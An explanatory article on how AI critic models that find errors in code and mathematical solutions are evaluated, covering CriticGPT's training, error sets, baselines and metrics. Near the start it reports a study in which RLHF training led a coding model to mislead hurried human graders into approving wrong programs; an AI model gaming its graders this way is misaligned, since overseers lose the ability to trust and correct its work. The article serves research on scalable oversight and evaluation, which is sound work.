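# Evaluating AI critic models that find errors in code and other model outputs

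## What a critic model is and how its evaluation is put together

A critic model, or critic, is an AI system that reads a question and an answer and writes a critique describing what is wrong with the answer. Researchers have built critics for summaries and general conversation, but most evaluations concern code. Writing code is one of the main uses of language models, and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) argues that people can judge more objectively whether a reported problem in a program is real than whether a conversational reply is good. The paper introduced CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI built on GPT-4.

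### Human feedback and its weak point

Crit models were developed to address a problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers: people miss errors in the answers they judge. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then have people compare answers and mark which is better, and use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict as a number how well people would rate any answer. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers earn higher numbers. With a reward model, people don't have to read every answer produced during training, but the reward model can only reproduce the judgements it learned from. If graders overlook a bug and prefer the buggy program, training makes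 such programs more likely.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) imitated hurried checking by rewarding a small coding model when its program passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to judge each program. They approved the trained model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often than those from before training, although the programs were barely more often correct. Their rate of approving wrong programs rose by 18.3 points. The trained model's code was harder to read, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the students wrote. The reward only simulated human grading, so the size of the effect may differ in commercial training. However, its verdicts correlated with the students' nearly as well as the students' verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

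The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that graders may also mark down a correct answer when they cannot follow it.

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Some proposals give the human judge help from other AI systems. In debate, for instance, models argue against each other in front of the judge. In recursive reward modeling, people train assistants on tasks they can still evaluate, then use those assistants to evaluate harder ones.

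Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tried a simpler form of help, the written critique. They trained models to criticise summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The approach assumes that checking a critique is easier than checking the answer from scratch. Someone who would never have found a bug may be able to confirm it once it is pointed out. This assumption often holds, but not always. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, one of CriticGPT's developers, recalls rejecting an AI reviewer's comments on familiar code and discovering only after an hour of digging that the reviewer had been right.

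### What goes in and what comes out

In Saunders and colleagues' scheme, the critic takes a question and an answer and writes a critique in ordinary language. They distinguish this task from deciding whether an answer has any flaws and from deciding whether a given critique is valid. Anyone who evaluates a critic has to do the last of these somehow. CriticGPT's critiques are slightly more structured, with several comments that are each attached to a passage quoted from the answer.

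OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement of CriticGPT, illustrates this with a question about file access. The task is to write a Python function that opens a file at a given path but refuses any file outside a directory named "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer came down to this check, shortened here:

```python
full = os.path.abspath(path)
if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
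    raise FileAccessError
```

The first line converts the path to a complete one and resolves any ".." ("one directory up"), so "/safedir/../etc/passwd" becomes "/etc/passwd". The second line checks whether the result begins with "/safedir". The path "/safedir/notes.txt" passes and "/etc/passwd" fails, as they should. But "/safedir2/notes.txt" also begins with "/safedir", so it passes, and the function opens a file in a directory that should be off limits.

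CriticGPT quoted the line with `startswith()` and commented that the check was insecure because an attacker could use similarly named directories or symlinks (directory entries that redirect to a file elsewhere). It recommended `os.path.commonpath`, which compares paths one directory name at a time and so distinguishes "/safedir2" from "/safedir". The comment was right about the error, but the recommended fix does nothing about symlinks, because neither function follows them.

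The bug is ordinary. *Partial path traversal vulnerability*, a page in GitHub's documentation for the code-scanning tool CodeQL, warns that a prefix check without a closing slash can allow access to sibling directories. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-34451 Detail*, a March 2026 entry in the US government's vulnerability database, Anthropic's toolkit for TypeScript programmers had the same flaw in the code that confined a model's memory files to one directory.

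When reviewing a longer version of ChatGPT's program, CriticGPT also reported that the function opens files only for reading and that it prints error messages that might reveal sensitive details. McAleese and colleagues concede that the critic overstated how serious these problems were. Evaluators use "nitpick" for a real problem that is too small to matter and "hallucinated bug" for a reported problem that does not exist. A single critique can contain a valuable catch, a nitpick and a hallucinated bug, so it is hard to give it one grade.

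Current code reviewers keep the basic format. They usually review a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared code base. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* recommends that the reviewer return a list of findings, each with a title, an explanation, a confidence between 0 and 1, a priority, and the file and lines concerned. The reviewer then gives a verdict on whether the whole change is correct.

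### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

CriticGPT was itself trained with RLHF, but on critiques instead of answers. For most of the training data, contractors deliberately put bugs into model-written programs and described each one.

1. The researchers sampled several critiques of each program from a model.
2. Contractors compared three of these critiques with a fourth, made from their own description of the bug. They rated each on seven-point scales: whether it mentioned the known bug, whether it left out any clear and severe problem, whether it contained nitpicks or hallucinated bugs, and how good it was overall.
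3. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall ranking.
4. They adjusted the critic to earn higher scores from that reward model, using proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. ("Policy" is the field's word for the model under adjustment.)

When CriticGPT was used, a search procedure also generated several candidate critiques and chose one based on its reward score and number of comments.

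Using RLHF to repair RLHF could be circular, because contractors who cannot find bugs in programs might also judge critiques poorly. Deliberately planted bugs reduce this problem, since a contractor who has just planted one can see at once whether a critique mentions it. The protection is weaker for errors that nobody planted, where the critic's training still depends on what raters notice.

In June 2024 OpenAI wrote that it was starting to integrate models like CriticGPT into its graders' work. Eighteen months later, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote in the blog post *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". CriticGPT had reviewed short, self-contained answers. The reviewers that OpenAI later trained as part of its coding models gpt-5-codex and gpt-5.1-codex-max can search an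 entire repository and run code, and they review every pull request inside the company.

The purpose has also shifted. CriticGPT was meant to improve the labels used to train models, whereas the newer reviewers check code before it goes into use. Whether this counts as scalable oversight depends partly on the definition. Trębacz presents it as scalable oversight, while *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Both claims can be true if "protocol" means a scheme such as debate and excludes code reviewers.

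### The parts of an evaluation

McAleese and colleagues found that, on programs with detected bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human-written one in 62.8% of comparisons, with a 69% confidence interval from 60.5% to 65.1%. This reported result reflects five separate choices.

The error set is the faulty answers that the critic reviews. Here it consisted of programs with detected bugs, which are errors that a model made by itself and an earlier grader noticed. The baseline is what the critic is compared with, in this case critiques written by paid contractors. The measure was overall preference. The ground truth, which is the judgement that the evaluator treats as correct, came from other contractors who read the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. The statistical summary was a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true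 value in 69% of repetitions.

Other researchers fill the same five places quite differently. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) pairs small critics with coding agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks over many steps. Its baseline is the same agent without a critic, and it also tests critics with no special training. It counts a task as solved only if the final program passes two sets of hidden tests, one that checks whether the reported bug is fixed and one that checks whether the rest of the code still works. Nobody rates the critiques. Its figures and CriticGPT's both describe how good a critic is, but they can't be converted into each other.

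Nearly all of this work uses two measures: recall, the share of real errors that the critic reports, and precision, the share of the critic's reports that are real errors. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) counts the matches between a critique's points and a reference list of points. It divides that count by the length of the reference list to get recall, and by the number of points in the critique to get precision. It then combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. A critic that reports every possible error gets high recall and poor precision, while one that reports only the most likely errors tends to get the reverse.

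Establishing ground truth also involves choices, as the file-access question shows. The question comes from a study of programmers, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). The study's grading scheme names two ways of escaping from "/safedir", the ".." notation and symlinks, but does not mention sibling directories such as "/safedir2". If a program blocked both routes but kept the bare prefix check, a grader using this scheme could mark it secure. A critic that then reported the "/safedir2" hole would appear to have invented a bug. Asking several experts does not remove the problem. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark for AI code reviewers, acknowledges that treating the experts' consensus as the truth favours the majority view wherever the question is subjective.

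The following example shows how much these choices can affect a result. Suppose a company tests its new critic on 100 programs, each with one inserted bug, and compares it with a general assistant prompted to do the same job. A rater counts a bug as caught if any comment points to the right line. The critic catches 70 bugs and the assistant catches 60. In the table, one part of this test changes at a time and the critic stays the same.

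| Part changed | New choice | Critic | Baseline | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original test | 70% | 60% | Critic |
| Error set | 100 programs with detected bugs | 55% | 62% | Baseline |
| Baseline | A newer general assistant | 70% | 78% | Baseline |
| Measure | Precision: real errors as a share of all comments | 140 of 350 (40%) | 90 of 150 (60%) | Baseline |
| Ground truth | A catch must also explain the cause correctly | 55% | 57% | Baseline |

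The choice of confidence level can determine whether the same scores look conclusive. Suppose that 42 of the 100 bugs were caught by both systems, 28 by the critic alone and 18 by the assistant alone. The critic leads by ten percentage points, with a 69% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 17 points, which looks like a clear win. The more common 95% interval runs from about −3 to 23 points. That range includes zero, so the test does not establish which system is better.

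The people who design the test therefore have a lot of freedom, and they often have a product to sell. *CodeReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores review tools by how developers respond to them, says that in vendors' own benchmarks "the publishing vendor tends to win". It also warns that its own rankings come from open-source projects and may not hold at companies that review code differently.

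## The errors on which critics are tested

To test a critic, an evaluator needs answers whose errors are already known. The evaluator should be certain that each error is real, because otherwise a critic that rightly accepts a correct answer may be marked as having missed an error. The errors should also resemble those that models make in ordinary use, because a critic that is good at finding artificial errors may still miss natural ones. Each common type of error set falls short on at least one of these requirements.

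| Error set | Where the errors come from | Is each error certain? | Does it resemble models' own errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs | Someone plants them in code on purpose | Usually, since whoever planted the bug can describe it | Often not |
| Detected bugs | A model made them and a person noticed | Mostly, if the person was right | Yes, but only the errors that people notice |
| Mined bugs | Programmers discussed or fixed them in real projects | Less so, since the evaluator reconstructs them from records | Unclear, since people wrote much of the code |
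| Marked solutions | Experts mark the first wrong step in a model's reasoning | Yes, where the experts agree | Yes, for the models that wrote the solutions |

### Inserted bugs and CriticGPT's tampering

The programs in the CriticGPT study came from data OpenAI collected to train ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python, extracted the largest block of code and discarded the surrounding text. Contractors then inserted bugs, a process the researchers called tampering.

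1. The contractor edited the program to introduce a subtle bug.
2. The contractor wrote an explanation of the bug, worded as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code. This explanation became the reference bug.
3. The contractor sampled three critiques of the altered program from an AI critic and checked that at least one of them missed the bug. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly.
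4. The same contractor compared and rated critiques of the altered program.

The researchers held back some of the altered programs for evaluation and used the rest for training.

The written explanation lets raters be certain of the error. Without it, they might be unable to check an obscure claim or notice what a critique had left out. Raters also agreed with each other more often when they had the explanation. Tampering also guarantees that there is an error to find, whereas many unaltered answers contain no severe problem. Critics trained without tampered programs did much worse on both inserted and detected bugs, although GPT-4 did the scoring in that experiment.

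The planted bug may not be the only one in the program, because ChatGPT wrote the original code and may have made other errors. A critic that reports one of those errors but misses the planted bug gets no credit for critique-bug inclusion.

The rule about three critiques is an example of adversarial collection, in which people look for cases that defeat a particular model. It made the bugs noticeably subtler, but it can also bias a comparison against the critic used for the check. Suppose contractors plant 50 logic errors and 50 misused library functions. Critic A catches 90% of the logic errors and 50% of the library errors, and critic B does the reverse, so each catches 70% overall. If A is used for the check and catches a particular bug with probability p, it misses that bug at least once in three independent attempts with probability 1 − p³. The rule therefore keeps about 27% of the logic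 errors and 88% of the library errors. A catches roughly 60% of the remaining bugs and B roughly 80%, even though they perform equally well on the full set.

OpenAI twice changed the critic that contractors worked against, and collected much of the data against ChatGPT and much against an early version of CriticGPT. The selection therefore put the baseline, ChatGPT, at a disadvantage on some bugs and a predecessor of the new critic at a disadvantage on others, and it is unclear which was affected more. The comparison with people is easier to interpret. Selecting bugs that AI critics miss should, if anything, have favoured the human reviewers, but CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs.

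### Bugs that a person had already caught

McAleese and colleagues built their set of detected bugs from programs that a grader had given a low score and in which the grader had pointed out a clear problem. The set therefore excludes bugs that graders overlooked, which are the ones OpenAI wanted a critic to find.

Because of this selection, raters judged the detected bugs to be less severe than the inserted ones, and they more often judged human-written critiques of detected bugs to be comprehensive.

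The headline result depended heavily on which set of bugs was used. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but only about 63% of the time on detected bugs. Part of the difference is probably that people have more trouble with inserted bugs, so CriticGPT is compared with weaker critiques. Another part may be that CriticGPT had been trained mostly on inserted bugs. We can't tell from the two percentages alone how much each cause contributed.

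Comparing CriticGPT with ChatGPT gives better evidence about training. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT without its search procedure had a larger advantage over ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on detected ones. It had learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On detected bugs it could even be less comprehensive than ChatGPT, which the researchers attribute to its being more cautious and less trained. The search procedure, which favours longer critiques, made up for this loss. The training did carry over to detected bugs to some extent, since CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on them than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

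Training and testing a critic on errors from the same source carries a common risk. The critic can learn what kinds of bug contractors tend to insert, even if some programs are held back so that it can't succeed by memorising them. The researchers also risked tailoring their work to inserted bugs, since for most of the project they judged their progress mainly by critique-bug inclusion on those bugs.

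### Bugs inserted by programs and models

McAleese and colleagues suggested that models could do the tampering instead of people, which might produce errors more like the ones models make naturally. Others have since built such systems, mostly to create practice tasks for coding agents. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one agent inserts bugs and another tries to repair them. The inserting agent removes pieces of code or undoes past changes, and its reward depends on how often the repairs succeed. A valid bug that is far too easy or far too hard earns it a small penalty. Failed repairs serve as new, more complicated bugs. Like OpenAI's rule about three critiques, this procedure fits the difficulty of the bugs to one model.

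A model told to create a bug may create an unusual one. Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared deliberate bugs with accidental ones in *BugPilot*. They told an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 either to break a code base or to add a feature to it, and counted a bug whenever an existing test failed. Most of the deliberate bugs involved either faulty tracking of stored information or unintended changes to data shared by several parts of a program. The accidental bugs had a more even mix of types, closer to the mix found in real projects.

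The accidental bugs were also harder for most models to repair. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 41.4% of them, compared with 54.6% of the deliberate bugs and 63.5% of a set built from human edits. GPT-5's repair rates followed the same order, but GPT-4o did slightly better on accidental bugs than on deliberate ones. The difficulty may be partly due to size, since adding a feature changed 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. The accidental bugs therefore resembled human ones much more in type than in scale. These results are for repairing bugs, which is a different task from noticing them in review.

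Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested twelve models as reviewers of code in Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. Each of 42 circuit designs had one version with a natural bug, which a code-writing model had produced by accident, and one with an artificial bug, made by automatically changing a single operator in correct code. The reviewers missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the artificial bug in 9 of 504 (1.8%), and ten of the twelve models missed more natural bugs than artificial ones. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator stands out, while a natural bug sits inside code that a model generated to look right. The counts are small, and every model reviewed the same 42 designs, so the results carry less information than reviews of 504 separate bugs would. The artificial bugs also came from simple rules, and a language model might plant subtler ones.

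Inserted bugs were thus easier than natural ones in Mahmud's test and harder in OpenAI's. The way each set was built could explain the difference. OpenAI's contractors made their bugs subtle on purpose, and the natural bugs in that test were ones a person had already spotted. Mahmud's inserted bugs were mechanical, and a simulation had exposed the natural ones, including any that a person would have missed. Knowing that bugs were inserted is therefore little help in judging their difficulty without also knowing who inserted them and how they selected them.

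Some evidence suggests that model-made bugs can look real. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), eleven people with Python experience tried to tell model-made bugs from bugs reported on GitHub. They were right 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But even if individual bugs from the two groups look equally realistic, the groups can contain different mixes of bug types, and one group may be easier for a critic to detect.

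Inserting bugs into existing code creates two further problems. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), a benchmark of security flaws that a model inserted into code from GitHub, warns that the edits may leave traces, such as a sudden change of style, that a critic could learn to recognise. OpenAI trained classifiers to check that its tampered programs had no such obvious traces. *Beyond Single Bugs* also treats the original code as free of flaws, so it counts a correct report of an older flaw as a false alarm. Commercial tests can have the same problem. Qodo, which sells an AI code reviewer, inserted defects into 100 real pull requests to create a test with 580 issues, and its own product scored best of the eight tested.

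### Bugs mined from software projects

Evaluators can look for bugs in the records of real projects instead of creating their own. These records contain an enormous number of bugs, but most are unusable. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built the CRBugBench benchmark from two kinds of record.

To collect bugs caught before a change was merged (accepted into the shared code), the researchers began with about 305,000 pull requests containing 1.4 million review discussions. They used rules to remove comments that were very short, came from bots or had been rejected. They then sampled 8,639 of the remaining discussions and used a language model to discard those about topics like style, naming or tests, which left 865 bugs.

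For bugs caught after merging, they began with about 195,000 pull requests that looked like fixes. To trace each fix back to the change that had caused the bug, they looked for the change that last touched the lines the fix altered. This method makes mistakes because that earlier change may only have tidied the lines, so Claude Opus 4.8 checked whether it had really introduced the bug. Further filtering left 689 cases. Claude Opus 4.8 was also one of the models tested, so the set may lean towards bugs that it can recognise.

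The researchers then inspected 40 bugs from the two groups and found that 37 were valid, meaning that the bug was real and a reviewer could have detected it from the available material. Because the sample was small, the true share of valid bugs could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 97%.

CRBugBench also shows the selection effect that McAleese and colleagues described for detected bugs. The best system, based on Claude Opus 5, reported 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging, but only 64.2% of those that people found later. All ten models did worse on the bugs found later. The two groups were selected differently and may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that bugs people miss are also harder for current AI reviewers to find. A benchmark built only from reviewers' comments could not show this difference.

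Mined sets are also incomplete, since nobody has found every bug in a large project. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 code repositories fixed in the 18 months after 1 January 2025. When AI agents searched copies of the repositories from that date, at most 8.1% of any agent's reports matched a bug on the list. Yet a panel of AI models judged 84% of the unmatched reports to be real bugs, and a person who graded a sample mostly agreed. Paina and colleagues estimate that even an agent that reported exactly the bugs maintainers would fix within five to ten years would score only 26% to 47%, because many of those fixes have not happened yet.

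The missing bugs are also skewed toward certain types. Wrong arithmetic and comparisons made up 19% of what the agents reported but 10% of what maintainers fixed. Failures to handle some kinds of input made up 8% of what the agents reported but 18% of what maintainers fixed. A score on this set therefore reflects both an agent's ability to find bugs and how closely its findings match the maintainers' priorities.

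Some entries on the list are probably wrong. An AI agent that checked the full list rejected 8.5% of them. In a sample of 100 entries, a person rejected 12 and the agent rejected 17, but only six entries were rejected by both. With so little agreement about which entries were faulty, Paina and colleagues kept them all.

### Contamination by training data

Another problem with public bugs is that a model may have read the bug report or the corrected code during training, and so can recall the error without having to find it. Evaluators call this contamination. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 104 papers, lists it among the threats to the validity of current evaluations.

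One test for contamination measures how predictable a text is to a model, or how often the model can continue it word for word. *ASAD* (2026), a study of debugging agents, summarises earlier research of this kind, which found the highest risk of memorisation in Defects4J, a long-established collection of bugs from Java projects. Newer models showed less sign of it. *ASAD* also argues that its own agents cannot have been recalling the answers, because they repaired at most 32.5% of the bugs. That rules out perfect recall, but some of the successful repairs could still have come from memory.

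Testing on code that has never been public is a stronger safeguard against contamination. Yang and colleagues added 800 tasks from two private repositories at a large company, and performance was up to 25.5% lower on these than on public code. Contamination is only one possible reason for the drop. In the private code, 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public code, and this difference accounted for a fifth of the gap. Reviewers of the private code also needed more knowledge of the project.

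Models are less likely to have seen recent bugs in training than old ones, but only until developers train the next models. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) uses recent pull requests and favors less popular projects, but concedes that some risk remains. Some of the fixes in *PROBE* may be old enough for the tested models to have seen them. If memory had helped much, the agents should have found the bugs with the earliest fixes most often, since those fixes had the most time to enter training data, but they did not.

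Inserting new bugs into existing code only partly prevents a model from relying on memory. A new bug can't already have been published, but the model may remember the original code and notice that something has changed.

### Mathematical solutions with the first error marked

Outside code, the most developed error sets contain step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. A critic must identify the first wrong step or state that there is none.

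In one example, the problem is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208° by subtracting a full turn. It then uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and gets 28 instead of the correct answer, 152. The experts marked the step with the false identity.

Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first error because later steps are hard to classify. If a solution wrongly concludes that x = 2 and then doubles it correctly to get 4, people can reasonably disagree about whether the doubling is an error.

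Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the solutions and could consult a correct solution. Three experts marked each one, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts gave the same verdict. This makes the remaining labels more certain but probably removes many of the subtlest errors. On the hardest group of problems, the first three experts agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed solutions that were kept.

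Checking only the final answer can miss wrong steps. In the marking, 3.5% of solutions to the school-level problems that had the right final answer contained a wrong step. For the hardest group of problems, the figure was 51.8%.

Test sets of natural errors become outdated as models improve. *OPV* (2025), which presents a model for checking long chains of reasoning, reports that most models with extended reasoning score above 90% at detecting whether a ProcessBench solution contains any error. The solutions came from older models without extended reasoning, whose mistakes tend to be more elementary.

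*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore used solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent competition problems, most of which required proofs or other open-ended answers. Experts spent over 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, a rule that settles the question Zheng and colleagues avoided. One model built to score individual steps scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. The problems, the models that wrote the solutions and the marking standard all differed between the two sets, so the drop cannot be attributed to any one of them. Pandit and colleagues also chose not to insert errors, because those in PRMBench, an earlier set in which a model had altered correct solutions, may not represent the mistakes that models make by themselves.

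Newer sets cover research mathematics, where experts are scarce and the sets are small. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) includes 16 AI-written proofs of research problems. Two or three mathematicians checked each proof, and they found 24 errors in total. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, introduces a benchmark of errors in research papers. According to the report, models tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos, since either may involve only a couple of symbols.

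### Why a set needs answers without errors

If every answer in a test contains an error, a critic can do well by objecting to everything. Mahmud paired each faulty circuit with a correct one for the same specification. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the faulty circuits but rejected 58.8% of the correct ones, while Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5% and rejected 1.8%. A test with only the faulty circuits would have made GPT-4.1 look slightly better.

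ProcessBench measures a critic's accuracy separately on flawed solutions (a) and correct ones (b), then scores the critic by the harmonic mean of the two, 2ab/(a + b). The F1 score combines precision and recall with the same formula. A critic that always objects has b = 0 and one that never objects has a = 0, so both score zero. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) calls rejecting a correct solution an over-critical mistake and treats a critic's strictness as separate from its ability to locate errors.

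A model's strictness can also change with the task. On the *Hard2Verify* task of finding the first error, GPT-4.1 had an ordinary average of 52.4 across flawed and correct solutions but a combined score of 21.3. These figures imply that it accepted about 93% of the correct solutions and located the first error in about 12% of the flawed ones. It was far too lenient with these proofs, although it had been far too strict with circuits, so testing a critic on error-free items from one field doesn't establish how strict it will be in another.

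A test set must also include enough correct outputs. Only three of the 16 research proofs are correct, so a single wrong rejection changes the false-rejection rate by 33 percentage points. Every task in CRBugBench has a known bug, so the benchmark measures only whether reviewers find it. Both sets on which OpenAI reported CriticGPT's results also consisted of programs with known bugs. The ratings for hallucinated bugs indicate roughly how often the critic invented problems, but they do not show how it would treat a flawless program.

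It is hard to be sure that a program is free of errors. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, re-examined pairs of correct and faulty programs from an earlier study. For one collection, the released checking code defined its tests but never ran them, so all 533 supposedly correct programs had passed, along with 252 faulty ones. When Farrag ran the tests, 26 of the 533 failed.

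Farrag removed programs with doubtful labels and had six AI models review the rest. When asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix, the models rejected 16.0% of the programs still labelled correct. Further checks found real defects in 79 programs labelled correct, including some defects that appeared only with unusual inputs such as very large numbers. Correcting the labels reduced the false-rejection rate to 5.9%, because many of the apparent false alarms had been right. However, Farrag concentrated the search on programs that a reviewer had rejected, so defects that every reviewer missed were less likely to be found, and accepting those programs would still count as correct.

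## What the critic is compared with

Even on a well-chosen set of errors, a critic's score means little unless another reviewer is tested on the same answers. If the critic scores higher, the reason may be its training, but it may also be a larger model, have a better prompt, write several drafts and keep the best one, or have access to files that the other reviewer couldn't open. Evaluators can attribute the gain to critic training only if nothing else differs. They rarely achieve this completely, but a good baseline rules out some of the other explanations.

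### The prompted assistant

The most common baseline is a general assistant told to find errors. The CriticGPT study used ChatGPT. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a model from which training can continue. McAleese and colleagues gave every model the same prompt, which they adjusted by hand to make ChatGPT follow the required format as often as possible. This reduced the risk that ChatGPT would lose only because its critiques were badly laid out.

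The amount of training was not equal. After the shared checkpoint, the production version of ChatGPT received much more data and computing power than CriticGPT, which put the critic at a disadvantage. The search procedure helped the critic by letting it choose among 28 candidate critiques of each program. The researchers made several comparisons in which these two factors varied:

| Comparison | Training after the shared checkpoint | Who used search | Result |
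|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT with search and ChatGPT | ChatGPT had more | CriticGPT | Raters preferred CriticGPT in 62.7% of comparisons on detected bugs |
| CriticGPT without search and ChatGPT | ChatGPT had more | Neither | CriticGPT was more precise on detected bugs but could be less comprehensive |
| CriticGPT with search and ChatGPT with search | ChatGPT had more | Both | Search made ChatGPT more comprehensive but did not bring it to high precision |
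| CriticGPT without search and a less-trained ChatGPT | Similar | Neither | CriticGPT had higher precision and higher recall on detected bugs |

The 62.7% preference therefore combines the effects of training and search. These are hard to separate because the search relied on the reward model from the critic's training, so ChatGPT also benefited from part of that training when it used the search.

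The less-trained ChatGPT gives the cleanest comparison. McAleese and colleagues trained it on a subset of ChatGPT's usual data, for a duration and with settings closer to CriticGPT's. From the versions saved during training, they chose the one that mentioned the most inserted bugs in a validation set of programs. They had mainly used this measure to develop the critic, yet the chosen baseline still had lower precision and recall than CriticGPT. This is good evidence that training on critique data produces a better critic than similar training on general data.

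The comparison does not show how much critic training would add to a fully trained assistant. To measure that, researchers could train one copy of the finished ChatGPT further on critiques, give another copy the same amount of extra training on general data, and compare the two.

A prompted baseline can also look weak because its prompt is poor. In their earlier work on summaries, Saunders and colleagues guarded against this by testing their baseline with two prompts, one with only an instruction and one with a few worked examples. They built the baseline, a general instruction-following model, from the same pretrained model as their critic. The trained critic wrote helpful critiques more often than the baseline did with either prompt, but the researchers found the baseline surprisingly helpful for a model that had never trained on the task.

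### The estimate of 30 times the compute

A developer who wants better critiques could build a larger assistant instead of training a critic. To compare the two, McAleese and colleagues trained GPT-4-type models of several sizes. They measured size by the computing power used in pre-training, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Larger models missed fewer inserted bugs, and critics without search missed substantially fewer than prompted assistants. The researchers extended the assistants' trend and estimated that an assistant would need about 30 times the pre-training compute to match the critic.

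The researchers did not train an assistant that large, and they call the extrapolation naive. Such an estimate can be sensitive to how quickly the assistant's miss rate falls as compute increases. If the miss rate falls by s percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute, and the critic is g points ahead, the assistant needs 10^(g/s) times as much compute to catch up. With a lead of 9 points, the assistant needs about 32 times as much compute if its miss rate falls by 6 points per tenfold increase, 63 times as much if it falls by 5 points, and 16 times as much if it falls by 7.5 points. The trend could also flatten or steepen beyond the largest model tested.

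The estimate applies only to inserted bugs. On detected bugs, where the critic without search did less well against ChatGPT, the same calculation might show no saving in compute. The estimate also leaves out what OpenAI paid contractors to insert bugs and rank critiques. Critic training was probably an efficient way to find more inserted bugs, but the figure of 30 does not mean CriticGPT was generally as capable as a model trained with 30 times the compute.

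### Human reviewers

The human reviewers compared with CriticGPT came from the pool of contractors who supplied training data for ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes to review each program. They could run the code and consult manuals, while CriticGPT could only read the question and answer. They could also decline tasks but turned down only 4%, usually because the text was not in English or the task was broken.

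McAleese and colleagues examined the human critiques to find out why the contractors caught fewer inserted bugs. They thought the main reason was that people working without AI help made fewer comments. Someone who writes one or two comments has fewer chances to mention the reference bug than CriticGPT, which commented on four passages on average. They thought the second reason was missing knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, and the third was the difficulty of the bugs themselves.

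"Better than humans" therefore means that CriticGPT caught more planted bugs in short Python programs than paid reviewers of this kind did by themselves. The comparison was sensible for OpenAI's purpose, because the critic was meant to catch what these reviewers missed. It is much weaker evidence of how the critic compares with a specialist reviewing code in a familiar project. McAleese and colleagues wrote that it was "surely possible to find some people that could outperform current models".

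On detected bugs, the critic is compared with contractors who wrote new critiques for the study, not with the original graders, who by definition had caught all of these bugs.

Both the critic and ChatGPT caught many more inserted bugs than the contractors did, so the critic's lead over the contractors doesn't show that critic training worked. Measuring what the training contributed requires comparing the critic with ChatGPT. The comparison with contractors is still useful to a company deciding whether to add an AI reviewer to its contractors' work.

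Two years earlier, Saunders and colleagues had found the opposite for summaries, where human critiques were helpful substantially more often than those of their best model. They used only answers in which people had found a flaw, which favoured the human critiques. Models improved a great deal between the two studies, but the task also changed. A contractor could handle a summary in about ten minutes, and may not have needed to understand an unfamiliar code library to criticise it usefully.

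### Classifiers that give only a verdict

A model may be able to detect that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. A verdict without an explanation gives a human grader nothing to check, so Saunders and colleagues compared the critic with a discriminator, a classifier that only judges whether an answer contains flaws, to measure how much a model detects but fails to include in its critiques. The difference in performance is called the discriminator-critique gap.

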